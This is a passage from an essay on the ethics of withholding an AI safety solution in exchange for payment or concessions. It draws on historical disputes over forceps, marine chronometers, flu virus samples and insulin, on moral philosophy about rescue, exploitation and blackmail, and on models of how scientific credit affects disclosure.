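Many histories add that Hugh sold the secret in Amsterdam in the 1690s to the surgeon Roger Roonhuysen, and some say he handed over only one of the two blades. The evidence for this sale is weak. Roonhuysen did have a secret instrument, but a 1782 review of Herbiniaux's *A Treatise on Different Laborious Deliveries and on Polypi of the Uterus* describes it as a lever that Roonhuysen invented. The review adds that the secret was very profitable for him and those who shared in it.

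Rediscovery helped end the Chamberlens' monopoly. The Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn introduced his own forceps in the early 1720s. According to White's *The Obstetrical Forceps*, the instrument became generally known in England in the first half of the eighteenth century, after two practitioners, Chapman and Gifford, introduced a straight version.

The delay harmed mothers and babies, though nobody can say how many of them forceps would have saved. The Chamberlens had a real difficulty, because any competent smith who saw the instrument could have copied it. But they had little to complain about, since Hugh acquired a large practice and a great fortune without selling the secret to anyone in Paris. Phillips writes that the family will never be forgiven.

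### John Harrison and the Board of Longitude

A navigator can work out how far east or west a ship is by comparing local time with the time at a known port. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a clock that is wrong by four minutes gives a position that is wrong by one degree, or 60 nautical miles at the equator. In the early eighteenth century, no clock kept good enough time at sea. Four British naval ships ran aground off the Isles of Scilly in 1707, with heavy loss of life, and Parliament responded by offering a prize for a solution.

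The Longitude Act of 1714 offered £10,000 for a method of finding longitude to within one degree on a voyage to the West Indies, £15,000 for two-thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree. The method also had to prove "practicable and useful at sea". Commissioners, later known as the Board of Longitude, would decide whether it did.

John Harrison, a joiner and clockmaker, presented his first design in 1730. His first sea clock did well on a voyage to Lisbon and back in 1736, and from 1737 the Board gave him money to build better ones. His fourth timekeeper, a large watch now known as H4, was ready for a full trial in 1761, when he was 68. His son William took it to Jamaica, and on arrival it was about 5 seconds out. The limit for the top prize was 2 minutes.

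The Board did not award the prize. Its members thought the result might be luck and doubted that a watch that had taken six years to build was practicable. In 1763 Parliament offered Harrison £5,000 to explain how H4 worked, but he and the commissioners could not agree on what a full explanation would involve. Harrison was reluctant to open the watch before he had his reward. This was an example of the disclosure paradox, since he would have had little left to bargain with once others understood the watch.

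William took H4 to Barbados in 1764 for a second trial. It was 39 seconds out, or less than 10 nautical miles, and the Board accepted that it had met the limit. But a new Act in 1765 divided the reward. Harrison would get £10,000 for explaining the watch and handing it over, and the other £10,000 only when further timekeepers of the same design had also proved accurate.

Harrison protested that Parliament had changed the terms, and then gave in. In August 1765 he took H4 apart in front of a committee of experts, and he received the £10,000 that autumn. The Board published his explanation in 1767 and paid the watchmaker Larcum Kendall £450 to make a copy, which performed very well on James Cook's second Pacific voyage. The Board also wanted Harrison to make two more timekeepers himself, but he was in his seventies and finished only one. He appealed to George III, who tested that watch in 1772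 and took his side, and in 1773 Parliament granted him £8,750. Counting the Board's earlier grants, Harrison received about £23,000 over 36 years, but nobody formally won the £20,000 prize.

Harrison had a strong grievance. H4 had twice kept time within the limit that Parliament set in 1714, and the original Act did not mention copies. One of his judges, the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne, favoured a rival method based on the position of the Moon. The Board's demand was still reasonable, because a navy needed a design that other people could build, and Harrison might have died without passing his on. But nobody had settled before the trials whether "practicable and useful" meant that others had to be able to copy the design.

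The delay harmed sailors, but it is hard to say how much of that harm the dispute caused. Navigators could use the lunar method from 1767, when Maskelyne began publishing the necessary tables, and good timekeepers remained too expensive for most ships for decades afterwards.

### Indonesia's virus samples

Indonesia withheld samples of H5N1, a bird flu virus, that were raw material for vaccines. Influenza viruses keep changing, so laboratories need fresh samples to track them and to make vaccines that match. For decades countries had sent samples to a network coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). *The WHO global influenza surveillance and response system (GISRS)* describes this network as largely informal and based on trust. H5N1 spread to people in Indonesia in 2005 and had a fatality rate there of 50–70%, according to *Better Pandemic Influenza Preparedness through Adjuvant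 Technology Transfer*.

Late in 2006 Indonesia stopped sharing its H5N1 samples. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, traces the decision to a vaccine that an Australian company had developed from a strain Indonesia had given to WHO. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia objected that developing countries provided samples for free and then could not afford the resulting products, and it wanted better access to vaccines in return for its samples.

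No treaty clearly obliged Indonesia to share its virus samples. It claimed sovereignty over them by analogy with the Convention on Biological Diversity, under which countries control access to their own genetic resources. Fidler finds the comparison poor because the convention was mainly meant to protect resources that communities had cultivated and cared for, whereas H5N1 had spread to Indonesia and everyone wanted to be rid of it. The United States argued that withholding samples would violate the new International Health Regulations, which took effect in June 2007. But those rules require countries to share "public health information" and don't expressly mention samples.

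In May 2007 WHO's member states asked its director-general to set up a vaccine stockpile and propose fairer ways of sharing benefits. Talks in Singapore that July ended without agreement. In September Indonesia sent samples from two fatal cases in Bali but kept its demands.

People in every country bore the risk of poorer surveillance, and Indonesians were among the most exposed. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, written during the dispute, calls Indonesia's refusal to share the virus "distressing and potentially dangerous for global public health". The pandemic that critics feared did not happen in those years, but Indonesia could not have known that it wouldn't when it took the risk.

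Indonesia's complaint was fair, and events soon supported it. When a different influenza virus caused a pandemic in 2009, rich countries secured vaccines by buying them in advance. Fidler's *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (2010) reports that the talks on a new sharing system had still not succeeded. In 2008, Fidler had concluded that withholding worked as a tactic because it forced WHO and industrialised countries to address a problem they had neglected.

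The dispute led in May 2011 to WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries agreed to promptly share influenza viruses with pandemic potential, and manufacturers that receive them sign contracts to provide benefits in return. For example, a vaccine maker can promise to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO, or reserve that share for sale at affordable prices. Companies that use the influenza network also pay annually towards its costs and pandemic preparedness. The framework gave Indonesia much of what it wanted, more than four years after it had stopped sharing viruses.

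The framework covers only influenza, but access to viruses can also depend on bargaining under other rules. *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines* describes the Nagoya Protocol, in force since October 2014, under which a manufacturer may have to negotiate separately with the country where a virus was found. In 2009, the laboratories preparing vaccine strains had the new virus within days of its reaching WHO's centres. The protocol has raised concern that such negotiations could delay laboratories' access to new viruses.

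WHO member states are trying to agree on rules for every pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Their assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but left the annex on sharing pathogens and benefits for later. The agreement cannot take effect without the annex, as Cullinan (2026) explains in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. In May 2026 the assembly gave negotiators another year.

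Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes the two main proposals. African countries want countries that provide samples and raw data to keep control of them, and users to accept binding obligations early. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules. Buder warns that strict contracts from the earliest stages of research could slow the work and encourage companies and scientists to bypass the system.

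The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without an agreement, although one co-chair reported considerable progress, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Further rounds are due in January, February and March, and the deadline is the assembly of May 2027. Indonesia is still involved and now speaks for a group of countries that want stronger guarantees of fair access.

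These countries may have less leverage than Indonesia had in 2007. Some negotiators argue that manufacturers can get a virus's genetic sequence anyway. A company with another source has less reason to pay for a sample, just as an AI company has less reason to pay for a safety method it expects to be rediscovered. Cullinan reports that Pakistan responded that finding data somewhere is no substitute for timely and lawful access.

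### Insulin for a dollar

In January 1922 a team at the University of Toronto gave a pancreas extract to Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old close to death from diabetes, and he recovered. Very few people knew how to make the extract. James Collip, the biochemist who had purified it, suggested that he could patent the method himself, and his colleagues feared that he would take it back to Alberta. According to a University of Toronto history, an agreement on 25 January prevented this. Collip, Frederick Banting, Charles Best and John Macleod promised not to take out a patent with a drug company during an initial period of joint work.

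In the spring of 1922 the team proposed to patent the extract and give the patent to the university, but medical ethics forbade doctors to profit from a remedy, and Banting at first refused to be named on the patent. The group's April letter, quoted in the University of Toronto's *The Manufacture of Insulin*, explained that anyone would be free to make the extract once the details were published, but "no one could secure a profitable monopoly".

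Banting, Best and Collip transferred their rights to insulin for one dollar, or one dollar each according to *The insulin market reaches 100* (Beran, Gale and Yudkin, 2022). The date of the transfer is also uncertain. *The Manufacture of Insulin* gives 1 January 1923, while the University of Toronto's *Highlights from the Archives* gives 19 December 1922 for the Canadian patent. The patent offices granted the Canadian and American patents in September and October 1923, according to *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy (1922–2022)*.

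Insulin is dangerous if its strength or purity is wrong, so publishing the method without a patent would have left patients exposed to bad manufacturing. *Patenting in the public interest* (Cassier and Sinding, 2008) shows how the university used the patent to control quality. To get a licence, a company had to satisfy the university about its scientific staff, factory and testing. The university turned down several applicants it considered poorly equipped or too inexperienced. Once it had licensed a company, it checked batches in its own laboratory and approved the company's advertising. It could also challenge the price, with a panel of three auditors to settle any disagreement.

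The patent also helped stop one company from taking over the market. Eli Lilly, an American drug company with a one-year exclusive licence, found a much better way to purify insulin and applied for its own patent in September 1922. The university's adviser thought the claims were broad enough to give Lilly a monopoly in the United States. The university encouraged a competing application from Shaffer, a researcher who had found a similar principle, and Lilly eventually handed its patent over. From April 1923, all licensees had to assign their insulin patents to the university, which could let the other licensees use them.

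Beran and colleagues report that by the 1930s Lilly was selling insulin for 3.5% of its original price. But the arrangement did not cover later inventions. In the United States, the price of a vial of one newer, engineered insulin rose from $21 in 1999 to $322 in 2019.

The discoverers gave up money more easily than credit. They quarrelled bitterly over who deserved recognition, but *Starvation in the Midst of Plenty* concludes that money played little or no part in the dispute.

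Toronto's approach might suit a safety method that is easy to apply badly. The holder could license it to every developer for little or nothing, on condition that they use it properly and share their improvements. But to enforce the licence, the holder would need a way to check the results, as Toronto had for each batch of insulin.

### Trials at sea and trials of AI

In each of these cases, people could judge the value of what was being withheld. A doctor can try forceps on a patient, and a ship's officer can check a watch against the known longitude of a port. The Board of Longitude could establish that Harrison's watch, H4, kept time before anyone outside his workshop understood how it worked. Indonesia's bird flu samples needed no trial because laboratories already knew what they could do with them.

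Harrison's voyage to Lisbon was good enough to attract funding but did not qualify for the prize. When the Board wanted stronger evidence, it could send a watch across the Atlantic and then repeat the trial. Nobody can run an equivalent trial of an alignment method for future AI systems, because those systems do not exist yet. A demonstration on current models is more like the voyage to Lisbon.

Even real trials can mislead. Mauriceau's patient was a single extreme case, and Chamberlen's failure with her hid the value of forceps in more ordinary births. H4's success on the way to Jamaica was also a single result, so the Board had some reason to ask for another trial. Doctors and navigators could at least correct such mistakes with further trials.

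Harrison and the Board of Longitude argued for more than eleven years after H4 first sailed, even though the 1714 Act set a numerical limit of half a degree. Most of the trouble came from the Act's requirement that the method be "practicable and useful", which was a matter of judgement. The terms for an alignment solution would have to depend much more on judgement.

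## Whether it is wrong to demand payment for a safety solution

Few people today defend the Chamberlens for keeping their forceps secret. The moral case against a researcher who will release a safety solution only for payment has four steps:

1. Releasing the solution would prevent grave harm.
2. Releasing it would cost the holder little.
3. Anyone who can prevent grave harm at little cost to themselves must do so.
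4. It is therefore wrong to make release conditional on payment.

Under this argument, a researcher can still ask for money, either by publishing a method and then asking the companies that use it to contribute, or by asking first and publishing whatever the answer. The argument applies to someone who would withhold the method if refused and, less severely, to someone who delays publication for months while bargaining.

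### The duty to rescue

*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) is the main source of the third premise. In Singer's example, someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. The walker ought to wade in and save the child, because muddy clothes hardly matter compared with the child's death.

Singer drew two versions of a general principle from such cases. The strong version requires people to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The moderate version requires them to prevent something very bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. The two may differ for a researcher who would lose three years' income by publishing. Losing that income is not comparable to many deaths, so the researcher must publish under the strong version. But the loss could well be morally significant,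 especially for someone with debts or children, in which case the moderate version would not require the researcher to publish.

Singer also denied that the presence of other possible rescuers lessens anyone's duty. A walker who sees other people standing idle around the pond must still wade in. Likewise, a holder cannot excuse silence because the company could pay, and a company that could easily afford the price cannot excuse its refusal because the holder could publish for free. Singer did accept that the help others have given, or can be expected to give, affects how much more is needed. A holder who has good reason to expect someone else to rediscover the method and publish it next month therefore has a weaker duty than one who merely hopes so.

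Many people reject Singer's conclusions about famine because there is always another person to save, so the giving never ends. *Peter Singer’s ‘Famine, Affluence, and Morality’*, a study guide to the essay, discusses this objection. The objection is much weaker for someone who holds a single safety solution, because releasing it once completes the rescue.

### Whether release would help, and what it costs

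Doubt about whether a method works weakens the first premise, though less than a holder might hope. Suppose a researcher thinks a method has a 2% chance of working, and a working version would cut the risk of an accident that kills 10,000 people by 5 percentage points. Publishing would save ten lives on average (0.02 × 0.05 × 10,000). If publishing also cost the researcher $300,000 in lost consulting work, as in the earlier example, most people would probably think the ten lives were worth more.

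But the researcher would lose the $300,000 for certain, for a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the accident. Singer's pond is a poor guide to cases with such low odds, because the walker can be confident of saving the child. Anyone who thinks the duty to rescue applies only when a rescue is fairly likely to succeed could reject the first premise for many alignment methods.

If doubt about whether a safety method works weakens the holder's duty to share it, the same doubt should lower its price. A holder who tells a company that the method will prevent a disaster, but tells critics that it is too speculative to create a duty, is being inconsistent about how likely it is to work.

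The second premise concerns what a researcher would lose by publishing, so years of unpaid work don't count against it. An outsider who gave up a $150,000 salary for three years has lost $450,000 whether or not they publish. Publishing would cost them the $300,000, though it may cost a researcher with no other use for the method almost nothing.

The $450,000 supports a claim to compensation, since the researcher has paid for something that benefits everybody. That claim is compatible with a duty to release the method first. The law of salvage, which rewards volunteers who save ships and cargo, works roughly this way. Lennox-King, in *Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard*, explains that the right to a reward rests on public policy, not on the owner's consent. If the parties agree on a price, courts can review it for fairness. *More on Unconscionability and Price Gouging Law* reports that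 professional salvors can justify much larger payments than ships that happen to be passing, because the professionals have invested in being ready. A researcher who has spent three years on a problem is more like a professional salvor.

The comparison with salvage has limits, though. The 1989 Salvage Convention, quoted in the British judgment *Voutakos, Re the Owners of the vessel v Tsavliris Salvage (International) Ltd*, defines a salvage operation as help for "a vessel or any other property in danger". Such property has an owner, who can pay the rescuer out of its value. No court will award a fee to someone who publishes an alignment method and then asks for payment. Asking before publishing may be the only way to get paid, which makes a modest demand easier to excuse.

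### When a deal leaves both sides better off

Defenders of charging point out that a company accepting an offer expects to be better off than it would have been without the offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) sets out a more careful version, the "non-worseness claim". This claim holds that dealing with someone cannot be morally worse than leaving them alone if one has a right to leave them alone and the deal benefits both sides, has their consent and harms nobody else.

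The philosopher Matt Zwolinski has used this claim to defend price gouging, which means charging very high prices for necessities after a disaster. Nobody blames people who stay at home after a hurricane, so it seems odd to blame someone who drives to the disaster area and sells generators at inflated prices to willing buyers. Similarly, nobody blames a talented programmer for choosing finance over alignment research, so it may seem just as odd to blame one who spent three years on alignment and then asked for a fee.

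Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the non-worseness claim. Jeremy Snyder argued that price gouging fails to respect people because it undermines fair access to things they need. *Price Gouging*, a blog account of the exchange, notes that Zwolinski agreed with Snyder on many points but defended the non-worseness claim. In *Price gouging and the duty of easy rescue* (2020), Elizabeth Brake bases her objection on the duty to rescue instead. The Conversation's *In Texas, price gouging during disasters is illegal* gives her example of a hiker with spare water who offers to sell some to a dehydrated hiker for a large sum. She thinks the offer is wrong because it risks failing to save someone who could easily be saved. Brake does not think sellers must give away their livelihoods.

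This objection is strong because the non-worseness claim assumes a right to walk away, which the third premise denies. The programmer who found a solution would leave people in danger by staying silent, while the one who went into finance has no solution to withhold. But if only those who look for solutions can acquire the duty to give them away, some people will have a reason not to look.

The claim also requires that a deal harm nobody else. In the earlier example of five AI companies, a sale to one company lowers the risk of an accident by 1 percentage point, which is worth 100 units to the rest of the world. Outsiders are better off than if the holder had stayed silent, but 400 units worse off than if the holder had published the solution. Which comparison matters again depends on whether the holder has a right to stay silent.

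The economic defence of price gouging applies only partly to knowledge. A high price for generators may discourage hoarding and lead sellers to bring in more. A safety method never runs out, so charging for it can only reward whoever did the work and encourage others to do the same. Many people may find that enough to justify the price. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2022), in *The Role of Economic Tradeoffs in Explaining Reactions to Price Surges*, surveyed 7,612 Canadians and Americans and found that they generally disapproved of unregulated price increases, but less so when the increases ultimately improved access to the goods.

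### How much is too much

A deal can benefit both sides and still be exploitative, meaning that one side takes unfair advantage of the other. In an example from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the total gain, yet the seller still seems to exploit her. So the holder of a safety solution who asks for 2% of what a company would gain cannot defend the price merely by saying the share is small.

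Wertheimer proposed comparing the price charged with the price a competitive market would produce if neither side were ignorant or under undue pressure. John Locke had made a similar suggestion in 1695, arguing that a merchant could charge the market price for an anchor, say £100, but that it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000.

The test works badly for new knowledge. Hughes, in *Pricing Medicine Fairly*, points out that in a competitive market without patents, rivals would copy a new drug and sell it for the cost of making each pill, so its inventor could never recover the cost of the research. Copying a safety method costs almost nothing, so its fair price under this test would be close to zero.

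Hughes argues that drug companies may charge enough to recover their research costs and give investors a market return that allows for risk, but not as much as they can get. On this view, back pay can exceed the salary a researcher gave up. If the outsider who lost $450,000 had started with a one in ten chance of success and would be paid only on success, they would have needed $4.5 million to break even on average.

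That is a respectable argument for a large fee, but only the researcher knows what the odds were three years ago, and claiming they were low helps justify a higher price. Stated costs also need checking. When Mylan raised the price of two EpiPens, which treat severe allergic reactions, from $100 to $600, its chief executive told Congress that the increase was partly to improve the product and make it more available. She admitted that most of the company's investment in it had gone into marketing and lobbying.

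The buyer can also exploit the seller. A researcher with no money and no model to use the method on may have to accept whatever a large AI company offers. *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* (Ferguson) reports a study in which people across the political spectrum understood exploitation as an unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes. That description could fit a company that pays $10,000 for a method worth $60 million to it.

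*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* is more permissive, arguing that the consent in many standard examples of exploitation is probably valid, and that if valid consent can make a transaction permissible, the transactions in these examples are not wrong. A company buying a safety solution has a legal department, so it is in a better position to consent than a thirsty hiker buying water. But the people an accident would harm have the most at stake, and they have not consented to anything.

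### Drug patents and payment without exclusion

If safety solutions earned nothing, fewer people would look for them. The same argument supports drug patents. The philosopher Thomas Pogge, who takes it seriously, sets it out for poorer countries in *The Health Impact Fund and Human Rights* (2009): companies that expect to charge high prices there may develop medicines that would otherwise appear much later or never, and poor patients can buy cheap copies once the patents expire.

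Pogge objects to excluding patients in the meantime. In the *Montreal Statement* (2007), he calls drug patents morally problematic insofar as they impede poor people's access to essential medicines. His later *Pharmaceutical Patents and Economic Inequality* argues that the problem would remain even if all incomes quadrupled, because a patented drug with no close substitute would still be too expensive for the poorest.

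Pogge's *Human Rights and Global Health* proposes making medical knowledge freely available and paying the inventors of each new drug according to how much disease it prevents. Under his Health Impact Fund, a company could choose to sell a drug at cost and receive annual payments based on its effect on health.

If Pogge is right, the need for incentives justifies paying inventors but not letting them exclude others from using their inventions. The holder of a safety solution could ask a government or a group of companies for a large sum in return for publishing the method, which everyone could then use. An exclusive sale to one company would be much harder to defend. In one respect, keeping the method secret while waiting for an offer is worse than patenting it, because a patent makes the method public and eventually expires.

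Such a fund may not exist when the holder has to decide. Hughes discusses a similar gap in drug pricing. Society perhaps ought to pay for the medicines of people who can't afford them, but that does not settle what a company should charge when society fails to pay. Likewise, the lack of a fair reward strengthens the holder's complaint against governments and AI companies, but the people at risk from an accident are not to blame for the missing reward.

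### The blackmail puzzle

Even if the holder of a safety solution is allowed to stay silent and allowed to ask for money, it does not follow that doing both together is allowed. Blackmail is a counterexample to that inference. *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (2012) describes someone who threatens to reveal a celebrity's adultery unless she pays. It may be legal to reveal the affair or to keep quiet about it, and asking for money is an ordinary part of business. Yet most people think that demanding money to keep the affair secret should be a crime.

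A threat to stay silent about a remedy differs from blackmail in two ways. The holder sells information that people need, while the blackmailer sells silence. The company would also face the danger without the holder, whereas the celebrity would be better off without the blackmailer. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* uses this second difference as a test. In blackmail, both of the victim's options are worse than what would have happened by default, while ordinary bargaining offers something better. If the default is that nobody found the method, the holder's offer is ordinary bargaining.

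Judging the demand requires a default to compare it with, and choosing one is difficult. If the holder owes it to others to publish the solution, the default should be publication, and demanding payment makes the company worse off than it should have been. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many accounts of coercion include threats to withhold aid that one has a duty to give. So the blackmail comparison can't settle the matter on its own, because its result depends on whether the holder has a duty to rescue.

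On another account, blackmail is wrong because the blackmailer bargains with somebody else's leverage. The threat to expose an affair works because of how the spouse is likely to react, but the blackmailer collects the money. Critics reply that if the person being blackmailed is entitled to privacy, the spouse has no right to the information, however much they want it. This reply fails for a safety solution, because people in danger have a much stronger claim to a remedy than a spouse has to news of an affair. A holder who sets the price by the number of lives at risk is using the danger to those people as leverage, although they have no part in the negotiation.

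Some demands are ordinary blackmail. A researcher might discover that a company's model deceives its users and ask the company for money to keep quiet. If the company pays, the users remain in danger. Withholding a warning in this way is much harder to defend than charging for a solution.

### Demanding that a company slow down

A holder may offer the method to an AI company on condition that it delays its next model by a year, because they think the delay would prevent even more harm than the method would. On most accounts this is not exploitation, since the holder does not benefit. The rescue argument also may not require them to share the method unconditionally, because giving up the chance of a delay might be a sacrifice "of comparable moral importance".

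Whether it is depends on the chance that the company agrees. Let d be the reduction in risk from the method, R the further reduction from the delay, p the chance that the company agrees, and k the chance that it keeps its promise. If the holder would really withhold the method after a refusal, the demand does more good than free release only when

p × (d + k × R) > d

Suppose the method reduces the risk of catastrophe by 6 percentage points and the delay would reduce it by another 3. For the demand to reduce risk more than sharing the method unconditionally, the chance that the company agrees must be above two in three if it is sure to keep its word, and above 80% if there is only an even chance that it will. The calculation leaves out the harm done during negotiations and the possibility that a less careful rival takes the lead during the delay.

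The chance of agreement is probably not that high. A delay could cost a large AI company far more than a fee would, and it would also cost the company's employees money. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* points out that nearly all staff at AI companies, including those who decide whether a model is safe to release, receive much of their pay in shares. Those shares would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models.

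A private researcher who withholds a solution to set national or industry policy also has no authority to do so, however good the intention. Indonesia at least acted as a government when it withheld virus samples to get fairer access to vaccines. Many people think faster progress in AI would save lives, and a holder who agreed could use the same leverage to demand faster releases. A demand for public benefit is more honourable than a demand for a fortune, but the holder is still risking other people's lives on their own estimate of p.

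### Who is asking

An unpaid outsider has the strongest claim to payment for past work. A salaried researcher has already been paid for the work, and the employment contract often gives the employer ownership of the result. Researchers can ask for a raise or threaten to leave, as valuable employees in any industry do, but hiding a finished method from their employer is harder to justify. If the employer withholds the method from everyone else, the company bears most of the responsibility.

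Donors have usually already paid for a charity's research, and they meant it to benefit the public. The charity might still want to sell a method to fund its next project. This also uses leverage for public ends, and it has the same weakness as demanding a delay, because the charity may give up a certain benefit now for an uncertain one later. It could avoid the conflict by publishing the method and charging companies for help in applying it.

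The duty to rescue is less clear in some ways for companies. A Jotwell review of work by the legal scholar Wolitz on drug companies lists five elements of such a duty: someone who needs rescue, a rescuer able to help, an emergency, a significant benefit and a minimal cost. An AI company may dispute that the cost is minimal if publishing would mean losing a market lead. Wolitz adds that donations and price cuts made for good business reasons may not fulfil a moral duty, even if they help.

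But an AI company differs from a bystander at the pond because its own models are part of the danger. It may also be obliged to do more than a lone researcher, because it can absorb a loss that would ruin an individual. And if it offers a rival a safety method on condition that the rival slows down, it can hardly claim to want nothing for itself, because it would gain customers from the delay.

### Which demands each view condemns

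The table assumes an independent researcher who believes the method is likely to prevent grave harm and would withhold it after a refusal.

| Demand | Strong rescue principle | Moderate rescue principle | Fair-price view | Non-worseness claim, with a right to silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Condemns | Condemns, unless the researcher's livelihood depends on it | Allows | Allows |
| Back pay | Condemns | Allows if losing it would be a serious hardship | Allows, with an addition for risk | Allows |
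| A fortune | Condemns | Condemns | Condemns | Allows |
| A seat on the board | Condemns, unless it would probably prevent more harm | Same | Unclear, as there is no market price | Allows |
| A promise to slow down | Allows only if likely enough to succeed | Same | No exploitation, as the researcher gains nothing | Allows |

Authorship is the easiest demand to meet, so it is reasonable to ask for. Withholding a solution to get it is very hard to justify, since a researcher can usually get authorship by publishing. A board seat is more troubling than its cash value suggests, because the researcher would keep power over a company long after the method had become common knowledge.

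The moderate rescue principle gives the most convincing answers. It allows a researcher to demand payment to avoid real hardship, but not to get rich from other people's danger. The non-worseness claim justifies demanding a fortune only if the researcher has a right to stay silent, and that right becomes less plausible as the danger grows.

A company may still have good reason to pay a price the holder was wrong to ask. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, an article about sweatshops, argues that people should sometimes allow wrongdoing in order to do more good. Refusing an extortionate price on principle would leave the company's users without protection, but paying it would encourage the next holder to ask for more. A company that pays should therefore at least insist on the right to publish.

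## How scientific credit encourages and delays sharing

A researcher can usually get credit for a safety solution by publishing it, so wanting credit often leads researchers to share their findings. But scientists who want credit also withhold results for months or years, because a rival could use them to make a bigger discovery first.

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described a norm among scientists, which he called "communism", that findings belong to the community. Scientists keep only a claim to "recognition and esteem". *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen, 2017) cites surveys in which more than 90% of scientists recognised this norm. Slightly fewer, though still most, follow it consistently.

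Dasgupta and David (1987), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, argue that the main difference between science and technology is social. Scientists hurry to disclose what they find, while technologists care about the income a discovery can bring its owner. An alignment researcher at an AI company belongs to both communities.

The main reward in science is priority, meaning recognition as the first to make a discovery. Under the priority rule, credit goes to whoever discloses a result first, so nobody can get it while keeping the result secret. This encourages scientists to disclose finished results quickly but keep quiet about unfinished ones. Dasgupta and David wrote, in a passage that Heesen quotes, that the rule "sets up an immediate tension" between full disclosure and the urge to win priority races.

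### Publish now or finish first

Suppose a researcher is working on deception in AI models in two stages. The first stage is to find a pattern inside a model that appears whenever it deceives. The second is to develop a training method that uses the pattern to make the model honest. Together, the two stages will earn 4 units of credit. The researcher has just finished the first stage, and a rival is working on the same problem.

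Publishing secures the credit for stage one but gives the pattern to the rival, so each then has an equal chance of finishing stage two first. Keeping quiet preserves the researcher's lead. If that lead gives a 70% chance of finishing first and earning all 4 units, and otherwise nothing, keeping quiet earns 2.8 units on average.

If stage one earns 1 and stage two earns 3, publishing is worth 1 plus half of 3, or 2.5, so the researcher waits. If each stage earns 2, publishing is worth 3, so the researcher shares. The researcher switches from waiting to sharing when stage one earns 1.6, or 40% of the total. The researcher is equally selfish in both cases, and only how the field divides the credit has changed.

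In the summer of 1958, Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes had worked out how a laser could operate but had not built one, and they had to decide whether to publish. *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?* (Boyer, 2013) recounts that they published the theory and applied for a patent. They got the patent, and a similar application that Gordon Gould filed a few months later failed because theirs had come first. But their paper set off a race among American laboratories, and Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in May 1960. Publishing the theory probably brought the laser sooner, but Schawlow and Townes lost the credit for building it.

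Waiting is less risky in Boyer's model of two equally able scientists than in the example above, because a scientist whose rival catches up can still compete for the next stage. When research is hard, meaning that success in any short period is unlikely, a scientist gains from withholding the stage-one result only if stage two brings more than twice as much credit as stage one. An easy second stage also encourages waiting, but the delay does less harm because the final result soon follows.

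The same reasoning extends to rivals who work at different speeds. Let c₁ and c₂ be the credit for two equally difficult stages, and a the researcher's chance of winning an open race for one of them. Against a rival who publishes every stage at once, publishing stage one is the better choice when

c₁ > a × c₂

In an even race, a is one half, which gives Boyer's limit. Against a rival who works more than twice as fast, a is below one third, and the researcher should publish even if stage two earns three times as much as stage one, because the rival will probably catch up.

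Heesen proves a more general result for any number of scientists and stages. If credit is proportional to difficulty, or if earlier stages earn more credit relative to their difficulty, the only stable outcome is for everyone to share every stage immediately. In one example, each of two stages earns 16 units of credit and one scientist works three times as fast as the other. If both share, the faster scientist expects 24 units, compared with 23.25 if she hides stage one. In another example, the scientists are equally fast, but stage two takes a third as long as stage one and still earns 16 units. Each scientist does better by hiding stage one, whatever the other does.

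Heesen accepts that in practice credit often doesn't match the difficulty of the work, and that whoever "puts it all together" may get a large share. The philosopher Michael Strevens is more pessimistic about scientists sharing unfinished work. In Heesen's summary, Strevens thinks each scientist gains by hiding such work, even though all of them would be better off if everyone shared, so they need something like a contract.

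A post on the forum LessWrong, *openness norms in agi development*, applies both models to groups racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Heesen's condition probably fails there, because most of the reward comes at the end, when a company has a system to sell. Strevens' contract looks more promising for safety findings. It works if sharing helps everybody without changing who is likely to win, and the post argues that safety findings mostly meet this condition. Developers that care at all about safety could then agree to share those findings and keep their other findings secret.

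That argument is weaker for safety methods with commercial value, because sharing them could change who wins. The post accepts that developers might break their promise in such cases and suggests looking for ways to enforce the contract.

Credit for partial results can slow a field down. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models scientists who choose whether to work on a problem at all. If partial results earn credit, some scientists may complete the easy stages and then leave, although they would have stayed to the end if only the full solution counted. This could happen with an alignment problem that has an easy beginning and a very hard final stage. The model shows only that this is possible, and in many cases sharing would still speed up progress.

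### How much a scooped researcher loses

In at least one field, the penalty for losing a race seems to be milder than the two-stage example assumes. In the example, the loser gets nothing. The nineteenth-century French scientist François Arago took much the same view, saying that "about the same time" proves nothing in a priority dispute.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied races in structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require each team to deposit its structure in a shared database before publication, and the database hides it until release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein could therefore identify teams that had finished the same structure without seeing each other's data. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

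The losing projects were only 2.6% less likely to result in a publication, but their papers received 21% fewer citations, so the losing paper got about 44% of the two papers' combined citations. The losing scientists' later work also received 20% fewer citations, and 34% fewer if they were novices.

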